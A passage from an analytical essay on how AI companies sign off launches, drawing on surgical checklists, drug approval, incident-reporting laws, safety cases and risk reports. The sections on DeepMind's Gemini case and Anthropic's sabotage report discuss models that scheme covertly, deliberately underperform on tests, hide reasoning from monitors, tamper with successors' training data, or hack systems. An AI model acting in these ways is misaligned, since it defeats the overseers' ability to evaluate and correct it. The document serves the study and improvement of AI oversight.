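The Danish study counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, a strict standard that may have missed items staff checked silently. The records and the videos agreed that the first two pauses took place in every operation, but the records were badly wrong about what people did during the procedure. A reviewer who relied on them could have correctly confirmed that the procedure took place, but could not have judged how well staff carried it out.

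A gap between recorded and actual compliance can arise without dishonesty. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* describes how nurses in Ontario had to document compliance that their hospitals then reported to the public. A nurse may reasonably attend to the patient first and tick the boxes later. Staff working to a launch date face a similar temptation, and outsiders who read a system card, like an auditor who sees only the medical records, can't see whether the checks were done as recorded. None of these studies measured AI companies, so we can't infer the size of the gap in AI from its size in surgery. But they are a strong reason to inspect the logs behind a launch file or watch some of the tests.

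Hospitals can also narrow the gap. After Brown and colleagues found compliance of 3.5 per cent, their hospital replaced the paper list with a reusable laminated form, coached its staff and changed the process in response to staff comments. Observed compliance rose to 63 per cent. Good use also seems to matter for patients. In research that the US health agency AHRQ (2024) published, teams that always stopped at all three points tended to avert more complications. As with the Dutch result, this may be because better teams are more likely both to complete the checklist and to avert complications.

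### Drugs that passed

Drug approval is closer to a launch sign-off than a surgical checklist is, because a regulator studies a new product once and then decides whether the public can have it. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32 per cent) had had a new safety problem. The FDA had issued 59 safety communications and 61 new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, and three drugs had left the market over safety concerns. The median time from approval to the first problem was 4.2 years.

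Much of this is unsurprising because the trials are small. The Hospitalist notes that most of the main trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the 3/*n* rule, a side effect that never appears among 1,000 patients could still affect 0.3 per cent of users, or 3,000 in every million.

The 32 per cent is the share of approved drugs that later had problems. It does not measure the FDA's sensitivity (the share of unsafe drugs it catches), because the drugs it rejected never reached most patients. The FDA usually judged that a drug was still worth selling with a stronger warning, so the figure does not mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes. A new warning is also partly a sign that monitoring works.

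The rate also depends on what counts as a problem. About 1 per cent of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* counted every new label warning as a safety action and found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69 per cent, had at least one. Without ordinary label warnings, the figure would have been at most 12 drugs, or 23 per cent. Anyone studying AI launches would also have to decide what counts as a problem, and a company that decided after seeing the results could pick the definition that produced the rate it preferred.

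Downing and colleagues also found that safety problems were 2.2 times as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on earlier and less direct evidence of benefit. They were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. The deadline result is consistent with time pressure distorting judgement, although difficult drugs may simply take longer to review. Speed itself doesn't seem to be the danger. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as others, probably because reviewers finish quickly when the evidence is clear.

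A newer study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing something like a waiver. It examined 560 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2019. The FDA sometimes approves a drug but requires the maker to carry out a further safety study. Among drugs approved after October 2013, those with such a requirement reached their first safety action in about a third of the time that other drugs took. Perhaps the reviewers' doubts were well founded, or perhaps the extra studies found problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Either way, the FDA gained something by recording its doubts and acting on them. An AI company could do the same by recording which risks its reviewers were least sure about and monitoring those most closely after launch.

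Closer monitoring may help regulators react faster even if it doesn't reduce the number of problems. A 2007 law gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs after approval. Doernberg and colleagues found no statistically significant overall change in the time to a drug's first safety action. But among drugs that had a safety action within five years, the median time fell from 3.1 to 1.8 years.

### When a checklist works

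The surgical list is best suited to common errors that staff already understand and that soon become visible. Operating room staff know that a missed antibiotic can lead to an infection, which usually shows within days. Because one patient in nine had a complication before the WHO study introduced the list, Haynes and colleagues needed fewer than 8,000 patients to see a clear change. Many items on the list also lead directly to a protective act. When a nurse asks about antibiotics, the patient is more likely to get them.

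Most items in an AI launch file are measurements. A biology test, for example, makes a model safer only if someone acts on the score. A test may also target the wrong harm, as the sycophancy case showed, whereas surgeons have long known that leaving a sponge inside a patient is harmful.

Some failures at AI companies resemble the ones that surgical checklists address. Anthropic left its biological weapons filters off contractors' chats, and OpenAI left its monitors off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In both cases, somebody needed to confirm that the safeguards were running. A short checklist that staff went through before each test or new deployment might well have caught both lapses, as long as they checked the system itself rather than relying on earlier paperwork. Such a list would resemble a surgical checklist much more than a launch sign-off does, because staff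 would use it hundreds of times a year and would soon find out whether it worked.

The comparison with medical checklists fails for the harms treated as most serious in AI safety frameworks. No AI-assisted biological disaster is known to have occurred, so nobody can measure a fall in the rate of such disasters. Attackers and models can also change their behavior in response to a safeguard or a test, whereas a patient's allergies are the same whether or not anyone asks about them.

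Drug approval is an imperfect guide to AI sign-offs. A pill's chemistry stays the same after approval, but companies change a model's instructions and tools after release. The 4.2-year delay also matters less for drugs, because many stay in use for decades. A leading AI model may be obsolete within a year, so a problem that took that long to emerge would appear after most users had moved to newer models. Early reporting is therefore more important for AI than for medicine.

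### Data that could settle it

Other industries learned from incidents by collecting reports of them in one place. Weidinger and colleagues describe how a US database of suspected vaccine reactions helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Officials then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. AI has the beginnings of such a system in two legal regimes and one company's voluntary policy.

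SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office should therefore receive both a company's view of the risk and reports of what later went wrong, and a researcher needs both to fill in the table.

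The public will see much less, because California exempts the incident reports from its public-records laws. The office will publish only an annual summary of anonymised, combined figures, which nobody outside the state government could match to particular launches. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on whistleblowers, the press and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues treat how to sort incident reports as one of the design choices California still has to make.

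The law also appears to leave out some of the most informative events. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover incidents such as the German wiki posts. Almost nobody was hurt in that case, but near misses are far more common than disasters, and researchers need common events to test whether passing a sign-off predicts fewer problems.

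The EU's Code of Practice has shorter deadlines for some incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days. The wiki posts didn't fit neatly into any of these categories either.

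OpenAI's voluntary policy covers more of these in-between cases. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI favours disclosure even when it isn't sure an incident matters, and that overruled staff can appeal to senior leaders.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Critical safety incidents | Serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm | Misaligned behaviour by models |
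| Deadline | 15 days | 5 days for breaches, 15 for harm | 6 business days if ready to disclose, 12 after a minor investigation, longer for complex cases |
| Who sees the report | A state office; the public gets a combined annual summary | The AI Office and national authorities | The public |
| Who decides whether a case qualifies | The company first, under the law's definitions | The company first, under the Code's definitions | The company |

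OpenAI's policy gives the public the most detail, but the company decides which cases qualify and can abandon the policy at any time. The legal duties are harder to escape but give the public less information. A regulator could combine the advantages of both by giving vetted researchers access to individual reports, along with the model's launch file and an estimate of how many people used it. Without the usage figures, the researchers would again mistake widely used models for dangerous ones.

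Even if every report were complete, researchers would have only a few dozen launches a year to study. Companies could get much more information from each launch by registering predictions before release. For example, a company might predict with 90 per cent confidence that between five and 20 of every 100,000 replies will show a particular failure. It would file the prediction, the definition of the failure and the counting method with an outside body so that nobody could change them later. OpenAI's researchers did part of this with their forecasts for GPT-5.4.

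If a company made 20 such predictions for each of ten releases, about 180 of the 200 should come true. If only 120 did, outsiders would know that the company was overconfident and could see which kinds of failure it predicted badly. Because failures in the same model are often related, the 200 results would provide less evidence than results from 200 separate launches, but still far more than ten verdicts of "passed".

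For a biological or cyber disaster, companies would have to predict the steps leading up to it, such as how many hours outside experts will need to get past a filter, or what share of planted attacks the monitors will catch. A company that delays a model to add safeguards could also register one forecast before the delay and another before the release. Nobody could check the first forecast against real use, but the difference between the two would record what the company believed its sign-off had changed.

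## Safety cases and reviewers who try to refute them

In a safety case, a developer explains step by step why it thinks a model is safe enough to release, so that other people can look for the step that fails. Even an accurate forecast of the model's failures doesn't provide that explanation. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and engineers now also use them for aircraft, cars and high-rise buildings. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argued that AI companies should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

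### How a safety case works

The developer of the invented chatbot that scored 99.4 per cent on 1,000 messages about suicide might claim that releasing it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of encouraging suicide. Nobody can test such a broad claim directly, so the developer divides it into smaller ones. One might be that the chatbot replies safely to people who are thinking about suicide, and another that staff will notice the dangerous conversations it mishandles. The test score is evidence for the first of these smaller claims. The argument is the reason the score supports that claim, here that the 1,000 messages resemble what people at risk write.

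A launch file can contain the score without the explanation. Once the developer writes the explanation down, a reviewer can point out that some people never mention suicide and decline slowly over several weeks. This objection is a defeater, a reason or fact that would undermine a step in the case if true. The developer can refute it with new evidence, change the chatbot, narrow the claim, or accept the remaining risk and say why. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case doesn't justify the release.

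Developers of AI models can argue that a model is safe in three main ways. In an inability argument, they claim that the model can't cause a given harm. In a control argument, they accept that it could but claim that their safeguards would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, they claim that the model could cause the harm but wouldn't. Inability arguments are the simplest to support with tests, but developers can no longer make them as models improve. For example, OpenAI could not have argued that Astra was unable to hack after finding that it could break into a hardened browser.

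### Arguing for and against

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer's team build the safety case and that challengers from inside and outside the company explicitly try to find flaws in it. Developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, and challengers are less likely to share them. The challengers also don't have to decide whether to launch, so the consequences of a delay should influence their judgement less than that of the staff who make a launch recommendation.

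Challengers can raise more doubts than a company has time to settle. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking each doubt, or "defeater", by how likely it is to be right, how much work it would take to resolve, and how much it would damage the logic of the case and confidence in its conclusion. A company should start with a doubt that is probably correct, would invalidate the argument, and would take only a week's work to resolve.

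The paper uses Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for building and examining safety cases. The method requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a small part of a safety case about hacking. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each component.

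If the seven components are independent and confidence in each is 99.3 per cent, the chance that all seven hold is 0.993⁷, or about 95 per cent. Adding up the doubts gives 4.9 per cent (7 × 0.7 per cent), and this sum is an upper limit on the total doubt even when the components are related. With 95 per cent confidence in each independent component, the chance that all seven hold falls to about 70 per cent. A full safety case with 70 such components would need about 99.93 per cent confidence in each to reach 95 per cent overall.

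Few people could honestly claim 99.93 per cent confidence in a statement about what criminals will do with a new model. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether any practical method can reach the confidence that catastrophic harms require. A developer can raise its confidence in a claim by supporting it with several different arguments, so that the claim survives if one of them fails. The developer can also make a weaker claim, such as "the chance of damage above a stated sum is at most one per cent", which may be easier to defend than "the model poses no cyber risk". This would also supply the numerical risk tolerance that Stelling and colleagues found missing from company frameworks.

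The component figures are also subjective. To make them reproducible, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method in which language models, instead of experts, give separate estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. Other people can repeat this at little expense, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different backgrounds. The paper found that estimating the numbers improved the case, even though the numbers were hard to trust.

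### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind has published the fullest public example. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which here means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Their case covers only the model's use inside the company.

DeepMind's inability argument made two claims. The first was that a scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. It would have to be as good as the most skilled humans at acting without its overseers noticing, and have at least a basic knowledge of what it is and of the environment it is working in. The second claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities. If the first claim is right, the conclusion holds as long as the model lacked at least one of them.

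This structure seems to offer the kind of backup that Barrett and colleagues wanted. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent confident that Gemini lacked the stealth and equally confident that it lacked the awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 96 per cent. But the argument also assumes that severe harm requires both abilities. If the reader is only 70 per cent sure of that, confidence in the whole argument falls to about 67 per cent. The two judgements may not be independent either, because a model that deliberately did badly on tests could have fooled DeepMind about both abilities.

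In April 2026 an outside team published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Stephen Barrett, who was also lead author on the confidence paper, led the review, and Bloomfield helped write it. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the team had little other contact with the company. METR had worked more closely with Anthropic when reviewing that company's risk reports.

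| Step in the argument | DeepMind's support | The reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm would require top human-level stealth | People under normal oversight can't cause severe harm | An intuitive analogy, with counterexamples |
| It would also require basic situational awareness | Expert consensus, citing two papers | The papers show that awareness matters, but not that this level is the minimum |
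| Gemini lacked the stealth | Poor results on stealth tests | Moderate support for the tasks tested, weak support for real use |
| Gemini lacked the awareness | Poor results on awareness tests | Moderate support for the tasks tested, weak support for real use |

### What the reviewers found

The reviewers had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming. The case did not define severe harm. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as harm large enough to affect humanity significantly and said that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers had to choose their own definition before they could continue. They chose a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, which is close to the threshold in OpenAI's governance framework.

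The setting was also unclear. "Internal deployment" could mean a few researchers using Gemini under close supervision, or any of Google's roughly 185,000 employees using it on products such as Android, Chrome and Search. DeepMind did not specify which teams would use the model or how anyone would oversee them. It was also unclear whether the case covered the model alone or with tools and long-term memory. These details make a large difference to the risk, since a mistake in an experiment affects a research team while a mistake in an Android update could affect people worldwide.

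The safety case also didn't say how long it would remain valid. It relied on the model lacking situational awareness, but situational awareness makes a model more useful, so DeepMind has commercial reasons to increase it. The reviewers wanted the company to state what behaviour would show that the case no longer held. OpenAI's governance framework already includes a requirement of this kind.

The reviewers then looked for severe harms that had required little stealth, and found two. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by one estimate, caused losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In both cases, someone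 with access to an important system made one bad change, and the ordinary checks failed to stop it.

The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the loss was less than half of the $1 billion in their own definition. CrowdStrike clearly meets the definition, but it was an accident. A model causing such damage on purpose would have to hide its intentions, as a defender of DeepMind's case might point out, but only by making a harmful change look like an ordinary mistake until it took effect. That requires much less skill than a long campaign of deception. The example therefore weakens DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, which DeepMind had supported with little more than a short comparison with human employees.

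DeepMind could probably repair this part of the argument by preventing the model from sending changes to live systems without independent approval, then arguing that these limits would stop a single bad change from spreading. This would be partly a control argument, and DeepMind would need evidence that the limits worked. The review is useful here because it identifies a specific safeguard that the original reasoning made seem unnecessary.

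The team also made its own list of ways a model used inside Google could lead to severe harm. In some scenarios, no one would notice the damage at first. A model might weaken the company's safety systems, deliberately or because staff relied on it too much, and a later model could exploit the weakness. A safety case that covers one model at a time can easily miss this kind of harm. The reviewers also thought that ordinary unreliability could cause a disaster, even in a model with no hidden aims.

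### How much the tests could support

To weigh DeepMind's test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely such results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They did not publish numbers because estimates would have been too subjective, but an invented example illustrates the method. Suppose a model without advanced stealth would do badly on the tests 95 per cent of the time, and a model with it would do badly only 5 per cent of the time. After a poor score, someone who started out undecided should be 95 per cent confident that the model lacks the ability. But if half of the models with advanced stealth would hide it or have skills the tests don't measure, the same score should raise confidence only to about 66 per cent.

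The reviewers based their first counter-case on this problem. They pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance, that the awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and that the stealth tests overlapped, so their number overstated how much they covered. In the second, they argued that DeepMind relied too heavily on human oversight. A model can produce more work, and produce it faster, than people can check. Its mistakes may also be more alike than those of different employees, so a fault that gets past one supervisor may get past many. People also check a system less carefully when they see a lot of alerts or have come to trust it.

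The third counter-case was that tests of a finished product are never enough for a critical system. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers must also provide evidence about how they developed the system and how their organisation manages safety. The reviewers concluded that behavioural tests alone can't justify a high-stakes deployment of a model whose internal workings nobody understands.

Few current launch sign-offs would easily meet that standard, and the reviewers acknowledged that the gaps were due more to the state of the field than to any failing at DeepMind. They found the argument clear and the tests thoughtful, and they commended DeepMind for making the tests public. DeepMind had been more open than most companies about the structure of its argument and had listed some of the defeaters itself. This gave the reviewers much more to criticise than a score and a verdict alone would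 have.

The findings don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, because a weak argument can still have a true conclusion. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in a release decision or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe to counter the authors' natural bias. If the case was only research, some of the criticism is harsh. For instance, the missing details about deployment would matter less in a paper meant to test a method.

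The review is also only moderate evidence for Assurance 2.0, because one of the method's creators took part and no second team reviewed the same case without the method. The team reported that one step, formally weighing the evidence, was a helpful exercise but didn't produce directly useful results. The team also noticed some of the most serious omissions very early. With closer contact, it could have sent the case back then and asked for the missing information instead of spending time reconstructing it.

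Time may be less of an obstacle than companies suppose. Six people working full-time could do four person-months of work in about three weeks, and Astra was released nearly four weeks after OpenAI first announced its concerns about the model. That was enough time for one round of review but probably not for several, and the reviewers suggest that outsiders might have to start earlier in a model's development.

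### When a safety case becomes paperwork

Safety cases have failed badly in other industries. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. In the Nimrod Review of 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had missed serious dangers that a careful study would have found. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a way to document this. The contractor left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved. An independent adviser endorsed the work without reading the contractor's reports.

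A buyer who checked only whether there was a safety case and an independent adviser would have found both. A safety case can therefore pass such a check without having any substance, just as a launch form can, and its length and technical language may make it more persuasive than the form. The adviser's conduct also shows that outside review helps only if the reviewers do the work and have some reason to object.

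Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm what their authors already believe. They work in safety engineering and think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the method without enough of its content. In their view, engineers should start a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI companies tend to write theirs after building a model, to explain why tests found nothing wrong.

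They compare this with an aircraft engine, which is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its design that reduce the chance of failure. Tests are only one part of the evidence for its safety. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions might include removing dangerous biological material from the training data or avoiding a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A safety case that starts just before release can't influence either decision.

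Feakins and colleagues take their example of a poorly built argument from a template for safety cases about hacking, the same one that Barrett and colleagues used for their confidence estimates. The template includes the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, and places evidence directly beneath it without explaining how the evidence supports the claim, which is what a reviewer most needs to see. Feakins and colleagues also warn that AI companies can't use the success of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as a reason to trust their own unless they adopt the methods that made safety cases work in those industries.

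The comparison with engines has limits. Engineers understand why a turbine blade holds together, so they can predict the effect of a design choice, but AI developers often can't predict what a change in training will do. OpenAI similarly says that it is difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour that nobody designed. Evidence from early in development would still help, but it can't provide as much assurance as it does for an engine.

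Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has a different objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people think less clearly, and he would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. This could happen because a team that has to argue that a model is safe will look for results that fit the argument, and after several months of work it will be reluctant to conclude that the argument fails. If the team only had to describe the risks, it could report an awkward result without undermining its own work.

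Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is largely a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to the thin version, which they also dislike. Their reply answers his point about evidence better than his point about clear thinking, because the people writing a thorough case still know which conclusion the company wants. Challengers can correct some of this bias. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case also recommends that reviewers list the risks themselves before reading the developer's list, so that they don't adopt the developer's assumptions.

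Challengers have biases too. People whose job is to find flaws will report trivial ones alongside serious ones, and executives who receive dozens of objections may begin to ignore them. Researchers could test Greenblatt's concern by giving two groups the same evidence, with a serious flaw hidden in it, and asking one group to write a safety case and the other an open-ended risk assessment. They would then compare how often each group found the flaw.

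### Testing what the decision-maker understands

Even a good safety case does little if the person making the decision doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this problem is getting worse. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Now companies work faster and can use AI to generate a document that reads well even if nobody has thought it through.

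Their proposal, published in August 2026, is to assess the decision-maker's understanding as well as the document. The decision-maker should understand four things:

- the argument that the system is safe;
- the system itself and where people will use it;
- the decision, including what will happen if it is wrong;
- why the company framed the decision in this way and not another.

The last item matters because someone can fully understand an argument and still be answering the wrong question. For example, an executive who has to choose between launching a model on Tuesday or Friday may never consider restricting it to a small group of users.

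For each item, the decision-maker should be able to follow the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how the conclusion would change if the facts changed, challenge it, and say how the case would have to be revised. One proposed test is to have the decision-maker defend the safety case without help from an AI system. Another is to have them find the mistake in a plausible but faulty AI-generated argument.

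The decision-maker then writes a personal understanding statement, claiming "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D" and giving the reasons. No executive can master every technical detail, so the decision-maker separates what they understand directly from what they take on trust, and explains why that trust is justified. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. A chief executive deciding whether to release a model like Astra, which broke into a browser, would need to understand why limiting access to its most advanced hacking abilities should prevent customers from using it to do the same, but not exactly how the model did it.

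The statement also includes any unease the decision-maker feels about the case. Barrett and colleagues want that unease to prompt a search for an awkward fact that was omitted or an assumption that was not examined. If the unease remains after the search, the company has to address it as a defeater. The testers who had doubts about OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o had no such procedure.

Barrett and colleagues also ask decision-makers to identify false but useful simplifications in the safety case and consider whether they are close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. For example, treating test conversations as independent is much further from the truth when staff have reused the same few scenarios.

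The evidence for the proposal is thin so far. The paper applies it to an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people, using DeepMind's safety case as a starting point. It also applies it to the argument that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. In these exercises, it was possible to write the statements and design the tests, and looking for gaps in understanding led to changes in the safety case, the system and the decision itself. But nobody took the tests, so we don't know whether they can distinguish an executive who understands a case from one who has been coached well, or whether executives who pass make better decisions.

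### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has moved towards requiring safety cases before a launch is considered. On 28 September 2026, it published guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks companies should have before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

OpenAI's guidelines cover training that discourages harmful behaviour, isolation of the model, and monitoring. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, they also assign another member of staff to write a dissent report after the training team has written the safety case. The report looks for weaknesses in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

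The individual veto is a significant change from OpenAI's launch process, in which the chief executive or a delegate has the final say. It lets one doubtful leader stop a training run without persuading the others. The leader in charge of a run is also directly accountable for its safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. That gives the leader a reason to take the case seriously, though it could also discourage them from admitting that the case has failed.

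OpenAI describes several provisions that would help keep a safety case from becoming paperwork. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The company should also have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do, and wants auditors to have enough access to check whether the case's claims are true. With those records, an auditor could carry out an execution check as well as read the argument.

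In late September, OpenAI was still putting these practices into effect and writing the framework that would codify them. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the guidelines do not yet commit it to producing one for every run. As 卜 describes them, the guidelines also do not specify how confident reviewers must be before a run can continue, or whether the public will see the safety cases or the dissent reports. The people with vetoes all work for OpenAI and will feel the pressures that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. If nobody uses a veto, that could be because the runs were safe or because nobody wanted to be the one to stop them.

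The dissent report also depends on staff feeling able to write a critical one. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers within days of publishing the guidelines. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Whatever the reason, the programme lost one of its leaders just as the company was putting the guidelines into practice.

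Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to using safety cases at all to decide when AI development should slow down. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he considers a plan that would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model was safe to deploy, and to stop development if they were not convinced. He thinks no one currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgements under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would continue as before with official approval.

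He also thinks such a plan would act too late, because a company could have dangerous methods worth stealing long before it tried to deploy a dangerous model. Waiting to slow down until a model is nearly too dangerous also risks not stopping in time. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the timing because they apply during training, but they would not slow a company down while its safety cases were still convincing. Westover would prefer fixed limits that don't depend on anyone's assessment of a particular model, such as a rule against using models less than six months old for AI research.

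Supporters of safety cases could answer that if nobody can make a convincing case for a dangerous model, the auditors should refuse to approve it, and the method will have worked. Anthropic's record offers some support for both sides. The company added safeguards when it could no longer make its case on biological risk, but it rewrote its policy when the next requirements could have stopped its work for years.

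## Overall risk reports and outside review

In a risk report, a company assesses the overall risk from its models. Unlike a safety case, the report doesn't have to conclude that a system is safe enough. The company can find the risk considerable and still give reasons for continuing. Anthropic made these reports a regular requirement when it dropped its general promise to pause. It has also let outsiders, mainly METR, review and criticise them, so there is now about a year of evidence on what outside reviewers find.

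### What a risk report contains

Readers of a list of passed tests have to work out for themselves what the scores mean together. Anthropic's current policy requires it to start with the ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe. For each one, staff describe what the models can do and how they tend to behave, which safeguards are in place, and how much risk remains. They then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

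Anthropic must also acknowledge a significant risk even if its own contribution looks small next to that of its rivals' models. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps choose the board) as well as from management.

The reports cover every model in public use and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. They don't coincide with launches, so Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of either kind.

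Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how long the reasoning can become. The misalignment section alone has eight main claims, several with subclaims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its notice. It also claims that its account of the possible threats is sufficient. A reviewer can challenge that claim by thinking of a threat Anthropic missed, whereas a list of test results contains no equivalent claim to challenge. Anthropic also lists reasons it might be wrong, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

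Each report also has to revisit earlier ones. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its February assessment of known chemical and biological weapons because it had since discovered that contractors' chats went unfiltered for eleven months. A system card for a new model would have had little reason to revisit that assessment. But Anthropic had made the more favourable February assessment without knowing about the gap, which illustrates GovAI's point that risk reports still rely largely on what a company says about itself.

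### Who reviews a report, and when

Anthropic has to get an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version can't properly assess its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a company under pressure to place a model below it would also have a reason to avoid the review.

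The Trust can request a review in other cases, a power Anthropic added in April 2026. The Trust had not used this power for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought it should do so next time.

The policy sets fairly strict conditions for reviewers. They need experience of testing AI models and of the ways such tests can mislead. Their organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither the reviewers nor their managers can have family, romantic or household ties to its staff. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a firm whose income depends entirely on AI companies continuing to hire it. The Trust has to approve the choice of reviewer.

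Reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, though Anthropic can divide the sections among several organisations. They assess whether the information is sufficient, the reasoning is sound, and the public redactions are reasonable. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish criticism, including of how Anthropic treated them.

The timing is less favourable, because management has already approved the report by the time the reviewers start. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

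About once a year, Anthropic commissions a separate outside review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments. This is an execution check, and the policy explicitly excludes the substance of the decisions from it. Reviewers of a risk report are supposed to do the adequacy check.

### The first two reviews

Anthropic tried this method before its policy required it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the chance that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research or tamper with the data used to train its successors. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

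METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out on the same day, 28 October, and agreed. METR had read the unredacted report and Anthropic's internal critique of it, and had questioned key employees. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR mainly doubted whether a model would have to write down its reasoning to pursue a harmful goal. If the reasoning was simple enough, Opus 4 might not need the written steps that Anthropic's monitors read.

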